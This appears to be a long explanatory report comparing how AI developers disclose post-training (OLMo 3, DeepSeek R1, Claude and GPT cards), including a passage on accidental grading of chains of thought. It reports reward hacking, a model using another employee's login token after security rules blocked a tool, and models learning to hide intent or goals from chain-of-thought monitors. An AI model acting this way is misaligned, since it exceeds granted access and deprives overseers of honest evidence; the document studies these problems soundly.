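SFT probably made the biggest difference. The base model scored 43.8 on MATH and the SFT model scored 95.6, but the comparison is rough because Ai2 tests base models and finished models under different settings.

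In a separate experiment on the 7B model, DPO raised the average score over ten benchmarks, both with and without RL. The model scored 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RL added and 74.1 with both. Ai2 ran each test only once, so small differences may be noise.

The gain from a stage also depends on what came before it. Ai2 trained another model, OLMo 3.1 Instruct 32B, to answer without a long chain of thought. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2 after SFT to 23.3 after DPO and 57.9 after RL. RL added about 35 points to this model but only about 2 to the first version of Think, probably because Think had already learned to reason at length from its SFT examples. If a developer reports a large gain from RL without describing the earlier stages, readers can't tell whether the RL was unusually good or the model was unusually weak before it.

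Even this report contains inconsistencies. One table gives the DPO version of Think 32B a score of 80.6 on IFEval, another instruction-following test, and a second table gives 82.3. Readers can settle this by downloading the checkpoint and running Ai2's test code.

### What outsiders have done with the material

Several research teams have used OLMo to study how to detect whether a model trained on a particular text, because testing a detection method requires a model whose training data is known. *WildTrace* (2026) repeated all three post-training stages on OLMo 3 7B with Ai2's published data. The researchers started each stage from Ai2's checkpoint of the previous one, so they could study RL without redoing the earlier training. They ran the DPO stage on only eight GPUs.

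*OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the previous generation, OLMo 2, which had 939,344 prompts in its SFT data. Ai2 took only part of some source collections, and the leftover prompts are a good control group because they are the same kind of text but the model didn't train on them. Without such a group, a detection method can seem to work when it is actually detecting a difference in topic or date.

Others have reused the recipe on different models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) investigates whether text about AI in the pretraining data affects how a model later behaves. It applies OLMo 3's SFT and DPO stages to its own pretrained models and leaves RL for future work. This reuse is evidence that the recipe works as published, though none of the three projects repeated Ai2's pretraining.

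### R1-Zero and group-relative rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was an experiment to see whether RL could teach a model to reason without any SFT. R1 is the more practical model that DeepSeek built afterwards. DeepSeek trained both from V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 that had only been pretrained.

R1-Zero learned through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same question, and each attempt's score counts only in comparison with the others:

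advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek gave one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning inside the right tags, with equal weight. Suppose each is worth 1 point and the model makes four attempts at 17 × 24:

| Attempt | Answer | Tags | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 (right) | Right | 2 | +1.41 |
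| 2 | 408 (right) | Missing | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 398 (wrong) | Right | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 398 (wrong) | Missing | 0 | −1.41 |

The average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so attempt 1 gets (2 − 1) ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.41. Training then makes the tokens in attempt 1 more likely and those in attempt 4 less likely. Two other terms in the formula limit how much the model can change in one update and how far it can drift from an earlier version.

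These rewards don't depend on whether the reasoning is correct, so attempt 1 would have earned the same reward if it had reached 408 by a lucky guess.

If all four attempts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question, so Ai2 filtered out such groups when it trained OLMo 3 with a modified version of GRPO. *WildTrace* likewise built its RL test set only from prompts that had produced non-zero advantages.

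Ai2 also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. With a reward of 0 or 1 and sixteen attempts, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each correct answer gets 1 if eight of the sixteen are correct. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5.

DeepSeek used groups of sixteen attempts per question and 32 questions per training step, so R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its score on AIME 2024, an earlier edition of the same maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

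The figures for R1-Zero's training data don't match. DeepSeek says the 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but its table of RL data lists only about 80,000 on maths, code, science and logic. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the table shows, or one of the numbers may be wrong. Nobody outside DeepSeek can check, because the questions aren't public.

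### How DeepSeek made R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 in four steps to fix this:

1. **A small round of SFT.** DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators rewrote some in a more natural style, and a language model rewrote others to match. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on thousands of these examples.
2. **RL on reasoning.** This used GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language.
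3. **A large round of SFT.** The model from step 2 wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 examples, to which DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, translation and other tasks. It then went back to V3-Base and trained it on all 800,000.
4. **RL on everything.** This covered reasoning again, plus helpfulness and safety, which separate reward models scored.

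In step 3, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, so the parameters from step 2's RL did not carry over to R1. The step 2 model influenced R1 only through the training text it generated, which makes R1 partly a distillation of that model.

In step 4, DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. In longer runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the helpfulness scoring, which is known as reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its results on programming problems got worse.

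| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 is only slightly better than R1-Zero at competition maths and is worse at the science questions. The extra steps mostly made it better at following instructions and holding a conversation.

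### "Trained with pure RL"

"Pure reinforcement learning" describes R1-Zero's post-training but not R1's, which included two rounds of SFT and some human rewriting. The two models are easy to confuse. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, for example, reports that DeepSeek used "pure reinforcement learning" to create R1, rewarding correct answers instead of teaching the model to follow human-selected reasoning examples. The abstract of DeepSeek's own paper, which is named after R1, also uses the phrase.

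The smaller models sold or shared as "R1" are even further from pure RL. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on the 800,000 examples from step 3, and DeepSeek did no RL on it.

R1-Zero and R1 both started from V3-Base, which had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of maths and code, and could solve 15.6% of the AIME problems before RL began. This matters because GRPO needs some successful attempts to learn from. An untrained model picks tokens almost at random, and with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens it would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵¹ attempts. Every attempt would earn zero reward, so every advantage would be zero and the model would never start learning.

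The contents of the pretraining data therefore matter when judging RL results. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which meaningless rewards improved a model about as much as correct ones. This can happen if the model has already seen the test questions, because RL then only has to bring out memorised answers. Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so outsiders can't check for this. Ai2 released RL-Zero models, trained with RL directly from the base model, and removed overlaps between the RL questions and the earlier training data.

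### What the $294,000 paid for

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The material released with it gave R1's training cost for the first time. DeepSeek again assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

| Part | H800 GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
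| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU hours match DeepSeek's description of the runs. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which gives about 101,000 and 41,000 GPU hours.

The total leaves out V3-Base. Adding V3's $5.6 million brings the cost to about $5.9 million. The total also leaves out pay for the people who rewrote and checked examples, and preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips. Scientific American mentions the base model's cost of about $6 million, but the article's subheading says only that DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000".

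### Whose answers did the model learn from?

In January 2025, news outlets reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told the referees during Nature's peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model would have taken in AI-generated text from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* says that some of the web pages used for V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek included them unintentionally.

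Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this reply as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's data, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without it.

That is good evidence that DeepSeek didn't need to copy OpenAI, but it isn't good evidence that DeepSeek didn't do so. Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*) that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve the algorithms. Others can use the recipe to test the algorithms, but they can't tell from it who wrote the 800,000 SFT examples, because a model trained on someone else's answers could go through the same four steps.

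Anthropic made a broader accusation in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and computer vision |
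| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading |

DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the total, but its 150,000 exchanges could still matter, since Ai2's whole DPO stage used 200,000 pairs. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against a set of criteria. The reasoning could serve as SFT data and the grades as rewards for RL. A technical report could accurately call the grader "a reward model" without naming Claude.

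Anthropic says it identified the companies with "high confidence" from internet addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It also uses the allegations to argue for tighter export controls on chips. Anthropic doesn't name any DeepSeek model that used this data, so its post has little bearing on the earlier dispute over R1.

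Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", but objects to competitors using false accounts and breaking its terms. Ai2 also trained OLMo 3 on the outputs of other developers' models, but it names those models. They include QwQ, R1, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Ai2 used to write tests for code and reword some prompts.

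A model's statements about its own identity are weak evidence of whether it was trained on another model's outputs. When DeepSeek-V3 came out, users found that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, but it could have learned this from ordinary web pages. Developers can also remove such statements from the training data, so a model that never makes them may still have been trained on another model's outputs. Ai2, for example, filtered out examples that mentioned other AI developers, even though other developers' models had written most of the responses.

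The training examples, with a record of which model wrote each one, would be stronger evidence. A company that suspected copying could also test a rival's weights for traces of its own outputs, using detection methods like those in *WildTrace*. The company would first need to know how often those methods give false alarms, which researchers can measure only on models with published training data.

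### Post-training's share of compute

Few developers publish enough to calculate how much of their compute went on post-training. These are some that did:

| Model | What the developer reported | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 147,000 GPU hours, on top of V3-Base | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% of the pretraining cost | Over 9% |
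| OLMo 3 Think 32B (2025) | 9 of 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs | 16% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B (2025) | Another 21 days on 224 GPUs | 22% |

The post-training share rises down the table, but the rows measure different things. DeepSeek's figures for R1 cover its main training runs, while Ai2's nine days also include trying different settings, testing checkpoints and waiting for an unstable cluster. Ai2 also didn't need all 1,024 GPUs for every stage. If we count only the GPUs in the runs Ai2 describes, and assume the first RL run used 224 like the later one, post-training comes to about 6% of GPU hours for OLMo 3 and 15% for OLMo 3.1.

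The share would be even smaller if measured in FLOP, because RL uses chips less fully than pretraining does. For the 32B model, 20 machines generated answers while eight updated the parameters, and those eight spent about 75% of their time waiting. In a test of the RL software on older chips, the GPUs generating answers reached about 1% of their maximum arithmetic speed, compared with 41% for the GPUs pretraining the 32B model. An hour of RL can therefore cost as much as an hour of pretraining but add far less to the FLOP total used for the EU's threshold.

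The figures for 2026 are thinner, since DeepSeek gave none for V4.

### What the pretraining count misses

OLMo 3 Think and OLMo 3.1 Think had the same pretraining, SFT and DPO, so their pretraining token counts are identical. OLMo 3.1 Think scores 20 points higher on IFBench because Ai2 ran RL for about three times as many steps.

Post-training can also have a large effect with very little text. R1's 800,000 SFT examples average 5,355 tokens each. That is about 4.3 billion tokens in total, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3-Base. Yet R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, while the ordinary chat version of V3, built on the same base, scored 39.2. RL is harder to express as a token count because the model writes most of the text during training. A developer can describe RL better by giving the number of prompts, attempts per prompt and training steps.

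The boundary between base-model training and post-training is also becoming less clear. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and chains of thought in OLMo 3's mid-training data, so the base model's token count now includes some material that used to be reserved for post-training.

As with Gemma's distilled models, OLMo 3's token count leaves out the data used to train its teacher models. Ettinger and colleagues write that OLMo 3 Think comes close to Qwen 3 32B with six times fewer training tokens. That is correct for the tokens each model was trained on directly, but Qwen 3 32B generated the preferred answers for OLMo's DPO stage, and QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, generated most of its SFT responses. Ai2 published the text those models generated, but it couldn't publish the data Alibaba had used to train them.

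## Claude and GPT: general post-training claims and later corrections

Ai2 published data counts and test scores for every stage of OLMo 3's post-training, but the training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one sentence on post-training. Anthropic writes that the model "underwent substantial post-training and fine-tuning", with the stated goal of an assistant that behaves in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a public document describing the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have.

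The sentence gives an aim but no method. From the training section, a reader can't tell:

- which stages there were, or in what order
- how many examples, prompts or training steps each stage had
- whether people, programs or other models scored the answers
- how much compute post-training took

The November 2026 card for version 5.2 doesn't seem to fill these gaps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found "no meaningful differences" between its training section and earlier ones. Simula's reviewers also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data, which usually means data that overlaps with the tests.

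The names "Fable" and "Mythos" don't indicate different post-training. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In version 5, these safeguards were classifiers that ran alongside the model and blocked or redirected some requests.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI writes that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning", and the paragraph on Astra is almost the same. This names a method, while Anthropic's sentence gives only a purpose. But OpenAI doesn't say there which tasks it used or what earned a high score.

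### Constitutional AI in 2022 and now

Anthropic used to publish more. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They started from a model that they had trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with most harmful requests. The method had two stages:

1. **Supervised learning.** The model answered a harmful request, such as one for help with reading a partner's messages in secret. The researchers then showed it a principle and asked it to criticise its answer and rewrite it. They repeated this up to four times per request, drawing each time from a list of 16 short principles, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.
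2. **Reinforcement learning.** The new model wrote two answers to each request, and another model judged which one fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgments and used its scores as the reward.

The paper also reports using about 183,000 harmful requests and training the scoring model on about as many AI judgments of harm, along with 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness. It describes the method in enough detail for other developers to follow, and several have used it.

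Much less is known about how Anthropic uses the idea today. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that it used the document at various stages of training, and that Claude used it to generate training data, including example answers and rankings of possible answers. These rankings resemble the second stage of the 2022 method. Anthropic didn't say whether it still uses the cycle of criticism and rewriting, or how much of the training depends on the constitution. The document has also changed from a list of short instructions to a long text that includes the reasons for its guidance.

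A writer can therefore safely say that Anthropic uses a constitution in training Claude, but not that Anthropic made Mythos 5 with the two stages above.

### Details in other parts of the documents

Readers can learn more about Mythos 5's post-training from sections on other subjects.

| Part of the card | What Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Paid workers help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" |
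| External testing | Some outside testers get versions without harmlessness training |
| Behavioural audit | A "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4.8 plays the investigator in some tests |
| Review of training data | The model did reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that included a card puzzle, some with very long attempts |
| Awareness of graders | In some coding tasks, another model scored the behaviour |

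Anthropic (2026) can give testers a version without harmlessness training, so that training must be separable from the rest. A helpful-only model was also the starting point in 2022, so Anthropic may still use this part of its old approach. "Preference selection" suggests that people choose the better of two answers, but Anthropic writes that the workers help improve "our models", which might not include this one.

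A better source is a document about risk. In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes several parts of its post-training:

- It based some of the data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on transcripts from earlier models.
- It checked RL tasks in advance for loopholes that would allow reward hacking. It fixed numerous problems this way but missed some.
- It monitored attempts during RL. In a test with realistic examples of such cheating, the monitoring caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe.
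- After staff had tried the model, it added several new RL tasks that penalised behaviour such as taking more access than the user had granted. Some of these tasks began after a misstep that Anthropic had written into the transcript, so that the model would learn to admit the error and avoid making things worse.

Anthropic says it rewarded the model on the new tasks only for avoiding the bad behaviour, not for finishing the job, because rewarding completion might have encouraged it to misbehave in less visible ways. This description is nearly as detailed as DeepSeek's paper on R1, but it doesn't give the amounts.

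Anthropic saves copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Unless it notes otherwise, the results in the Mythos 5 card come from the final snapshots. For example, it notes that it used "a somewhat different version" of the model to study how awareness of graders changed during training. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published observations on an early snapshot, which its fuller report calls "Model 3 Early". The observations are dated 23 September, about seven weeks before the release. METR drafted the summary for the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anyone quoting the summary should describe it as a jointly edited account of an early version.

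### Intended effects and measured effects

Training can miss its aim even when the aim is sincere. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 follows the constitution and reports good results. Part of this claim rests on a broad audit of about 2,900 sessions per model, in which one Claude model probed Mythos 5 and another scored its behaviour. The audit measures average behaviour under Anthropic's own test. In one session, security rules blocked a tool that Mythos 5 needed. It found another employee's login token, called using it "ethically questionable" in its reasoning, and used it anyway.

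The average also doesn't show which part of the training worked. Showing that requires a known change and a test of its result, and one example comes close. In the risk update, Anthropic reports that it had recently dealt with too many refusals of requests for help with AI safety research. It traced them to an imbalance between datasets about safety, which caused refusals of prompts written in a certain style, and corrected the imbalance without training on safety research requests. Mythos 5 later had the lowest refusal rate on such requests of any Claude model tested. This fits the explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say which model had the problem, and other training changes could also have lowered the rate.

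Controlled experiments are better evidence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that resembled the test also improved the test score, but separate audits showed no improvement. Anthropic could have described both kinds of training as "trained to behave ethically", and only the separate audits revealed the difference.

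Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible because some training carries over to new situations and some does not, so developers have to test for it.

Mythos 5's coding tasks are an example of training that only partly carried over. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 increasingly represented the idea that something was grading it during training. This happened mostly in tasks where a model scored the behaviour and a clever presentation could win points. When researchers weakened that internal signal, Mythos 5 became less likely to flag minor choices as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct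 or declare that it was following instructions, and its reward fell.

The signal was much weaker in transcripts of real work inside Anthropic, so some of what training rewarded was a style aimed at the grader. Anthropic describes the effects as mostly superficial and found no serious misbehaviour when it weakened the signal. It also found that making the training prompts more like real work reduced these habits but barely changed the awareness of grading, so the habits must have other causes too.

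### When the grader could read the reasoning

Some claims about post-training can be wrong even when the developer believes them. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to score what a model does during RL without grading its chain of thought.

Suppose a model answers a history question twice and guesses both times. In the first attempt, it writes in its reasoning, "I don't know this, so I'll guess." In the second, it only writes a date. If both dates are right and the grader sees only the answers, both attempts get the same score. If the grader also sees the reasoning, it may give the first attempt a lower score because the model admitted to guessing. RL then makes the admission less likely, but the model may go on guessing.

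OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported an experiment in which penalising a model's "bad thoughts" didn't stop most of its misbehaviour but taught it to hide its intent. Anyone judging the model by its chain of thought would have believed its behaviour had improved much more than it had.

In the April 2026 risk update, Anthropic wrote that it does not train against chains of thought, but listed two exceptions. It had filtered some SFT data using tools with access to the reasoning. A technical error had also given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes (attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems.

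The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. People often repeat the 8% figure for all three models, but Anthropic reported it only for Mythos Preview, so the share for the other two could be higher or lower.

Anthropic had already found a separate and much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6's training. In June, two months after the risk update, it disclosed that "technical errors" had again led to accidental supervision of the chain of thought, this time for Mythos 5. It said this affected "a small fraction of episodes" but gave no number.

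Letting a grader see the reasoning doesn't always put pressure on it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would give the same score whether or not it could read the reasoning. If the grader is a language model told to judge the whole attempt, the reasoning can easily affect the score. Anthropic doesn't say in the risk update how many of the exposed episodes had each kind of grader. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of episodes in which this error could have done damage, and the true share may be far lower.

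Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning. It thought the error could plausibly have affected the model's ability to reason without writing its thoughts down or to keep a secret. It still saw a low overall risk that contamination or overfitting in training had distorted its alignment tests.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI then found the problem in its own training. It built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically, ran it over past training runs, and discovered that some graders had been reading chains of thought. OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Most of what follows comes from Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

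| Model | What could see the reasoning | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Reward code | About 8% of RL episodes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Reward code, through the same error | No separate figure from Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Undisclosed | "A small fraction of episodes" |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | A language model acting as grader | 1.5% of attempts |

The percentages can't be used to rank the companies. OpenAI's graders were language models, which are more likely to react to the reasoning than simple code. Redwood also couldn't tell whether the 1.5% referred to all the RL training or only the affected part. Neither company disclosed the total number of attempts, so 1.5% of one run could be more training than 8% of another.

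In one of several tests for damage, OpenAI compared the scores from a grader that could see the reasoning with those from a grader that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions, so seeing the reasoning had no obvious effect on the scores.

OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what a model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in the score. It didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which would presumably have cost much more.

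OpenAI also deliberately graded chains of thought in experiments. All but one involved more affected attempts than any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured didn't change. It concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have had a substantial effect.

### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining 20% came from effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

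For example, two blind graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time. If seeing the reasoning changed only 1% of the scores, this comparison could miss the effect, even though 1% of a huge training run could be a lot of training.

Redwood also described a hypothetical case in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader gave those attempts a worse score. The model would learn to stop writing this, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would stay the same. Researchers would lose the one sign that something was wrong with the model's goals.

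In this example, Redwood multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, but the answer is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 attempts in a million. If the whole RL run involved ten trillion tokens, as the review suggests it might have, about 150 million tokens would have taught the model to hide its goals. The pressure is a tenth of what the review implies, which makes the scenario less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

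Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. It added that monitoring such a model would probably still work in one sense, because the model's reasoning would usually show when it was about to do something harmful. But researchers would know less about the model's goals, and later models that learned from its outputs could inherit the problem.

OpenAI's experiments with deliberate grading are informative only about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. A model might stop mentioning its goals much sooner or much later than it starts to sound more confident. Redwood asked OpenAI to run versions of the experiments that test when a model stops mentioning its goals.

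In response, OpenAI revised the post to address Redwood's main criticisms and answer the reviewer's most important questions. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought the hypothetical case was unlikely but couldn't share the reason. They left out the amount of RL compute because it was commercially sensitive, although Redwood considered the scale of the training the most important fact missing from the post. The secrecy that keeps training sections short can therefore also prevent outsiders from checking a safety argument.

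Redwood found the post very reasonable for a reader who trusts OpenAI and assumes that the missing facts are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects OpenAI of reporting selectively.

### Which other results this affects

Accidental grading matters to readers of a card because developers use chains of thought as evidence for other claims. A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence if training may have rewarded the model for producing one.

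The size of the effect depends on how much training changed the reasoning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that a model with the problem would mention it somewhere in the reviewed reasoning 60% of the time. If reviewers find no mention, the chance falls to about 4%:

0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4%

Now suppose that training has made such mentions rarer, so that a model with the problem would mention it only 10% of the time. The same clean review lowers the chance only to about 9%:

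0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but they show how a review can find nothing in both cases and be worth much less in the second.

Some results in the Mythos 5 card depend on written reasoning far more than others:

| Result | Main evidence | Effect of grading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Final answers | Little or none |
| Reckless actions in test environments | What the model did | Little |
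| Awareness of being graded | Internal activity | Little |
| No sign of unexpected goals during training | Summaries of transcripts, including reasoning | Weaker evidence |
| How easily a monitor can follow the reasoning | The chain of thought | Directly affected |

For the fourth result, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from RL training, used older Claude models to summarise them and flag anything strange, and had researchers read a selection. Anthropic found "no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals". A sample this large can reveal rare problems that appear in the text, but not problems that the model has learned not to write about.

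The same review also found that in a few tasks with very long attempts, Mythos 5's reasoning turned into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, though it usually returned to normal before the model used a tool or answered a person. The worst case was the card puzzle. Nobody has shown that accidental grading caused this, but reviewers would have trouble with such text whatever its cause.

Evidence from inside the model is a useful check because the chain of thought can leave out a good deal. In Mythos 5's coding tasks, a monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes for signs of grader awareness than the tool that translated the model's internal activity. That tool makes errors, though, and Anthropic's measures of whether a model suspects a test often gave conflicting results.

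Training can affect a model's chains of thought even if a company keeps a promise not to grade them. Redwood Research points out that RL on a model's answers can change how it reasons, and that SFT on an earlier model's outputs can pass on that model's habits. Redwood thought both could easily matter more than OpenAI's accident.

### Corrections in later documents

In February, the Opus 4.6 card disclosed a small error in grading, but Anthropic didn't disclose the larger error until April, in a document about a different model. To find corrections, readers have to check the documents for newer models as well as the older card's change log.

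The same applies to scores. The Mythos 5 card corrects earlier results on a test that asks a model to make a small language model train faster. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic found a bug that made the result depend on which processor each run used. On a fixed processor, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 times to 61 times. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic had mistakenly printed 16.53 times in the original card, though its own analysis gave 22.33, and the new test gave 35.52.

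Overall ratings change too. The summary in early versions of the Mythos 5 card described the risk from misalignment as "low". On 25 June Anthropic corrected this to "very low", to match the detailed section. In September Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the card for version 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. An article that quotes Anthropic as rating the risk "low" could therefore be repeating the early error or reporting the later change.

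### "Trained to", "with the goal of" and "aligned with"

These phrases are common in cards from closed labs, and readers often take them as stronger claims than they are.

**"Trained to"** describes what the developer tried to teach, but not how often the model does it. OpenAI's phrase "trained to think before they answer" is easy to confirm, since the models visibly write out reasoning or take time over it. A phrase like "trained to refuse dangerous requests" needs a refusal rate to support it, preferably measured on requests that don't resemble the training examples. The same caution applies to "learns to". OpenAI writes in the GPT-5 card that its models learn to "recognize their mistakes", which would be true even if they recognised only some of them.

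**"With the goal of"** is weaker still, because it would be true even if the training had failed completely. Readers can use the stated goal to decide what to look for in the rest of the document. If the document includes no test of that goal, it provides no evidence that the developer achieved it.

**"Aligned with"** can refer to an aim, a test result or a general judgment, so it helps to ask who measured the alignment, how, and compared with what. In the Mythos 5 card's summary, Anthropic writes that the model shows "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". This claim rests on a measured comparison using Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic developed. Other developers could run the tool themselves and dispute the result.

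In the training section, the same word supports a much weaker claim. The phrase about behaviour that "aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution" comes after "with the goal of", so it describes an aim. An accurate paraphrase is that Anthropic trained the model further, by methods the section doesn't name, hoping it would behave as the constitution describes.

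## How the labs' disclosures compare

Most developers disclose less than Ai2, which published nearly everything about OLMo 3, and more than Anthropic, which described Mythos 5's post-training in one sentence. The table compares a leading model from each of eleven developers. S means stated, D derived, E estimated and U undisclosed. A dash means it is unclear whether the developer has published the information, and "kinds" means the developer names types of data source without giving amounts.

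| Model and date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute or hardware | Data sources | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 OLMo 3 32B (Nov 2025) | 32B (S) | 32B (S) | 5.5T (S) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP (D) | The data itself (S) | SFT, DPO and RL, with data (S) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (Apr 2026) | 1.6T (S) | 49B (S) | 33T (S) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (D) | Kinds (S) | SFT, RL, distillation (S) |
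| Alibaba Qwen 3 (May 2025) | 235B (S) | 22B (S) | 36T (S) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (D) | Kinds (S) | SFT and RL in four stages (S) |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | 2.8T (S) | 104B (S) | – | – | – | SFT, RL, distillation (S) |
| Mistral Large 4 (Oct 2026) | 1T (S) | 49B (S) | – | 4,000 GPUs for two months (S); 1.0 to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (E) | – | RL, no amounts (S) |
| Amazon Ergo (Dec 2026) | 1.1T (S) | 55B (S) | – | – | – | – |
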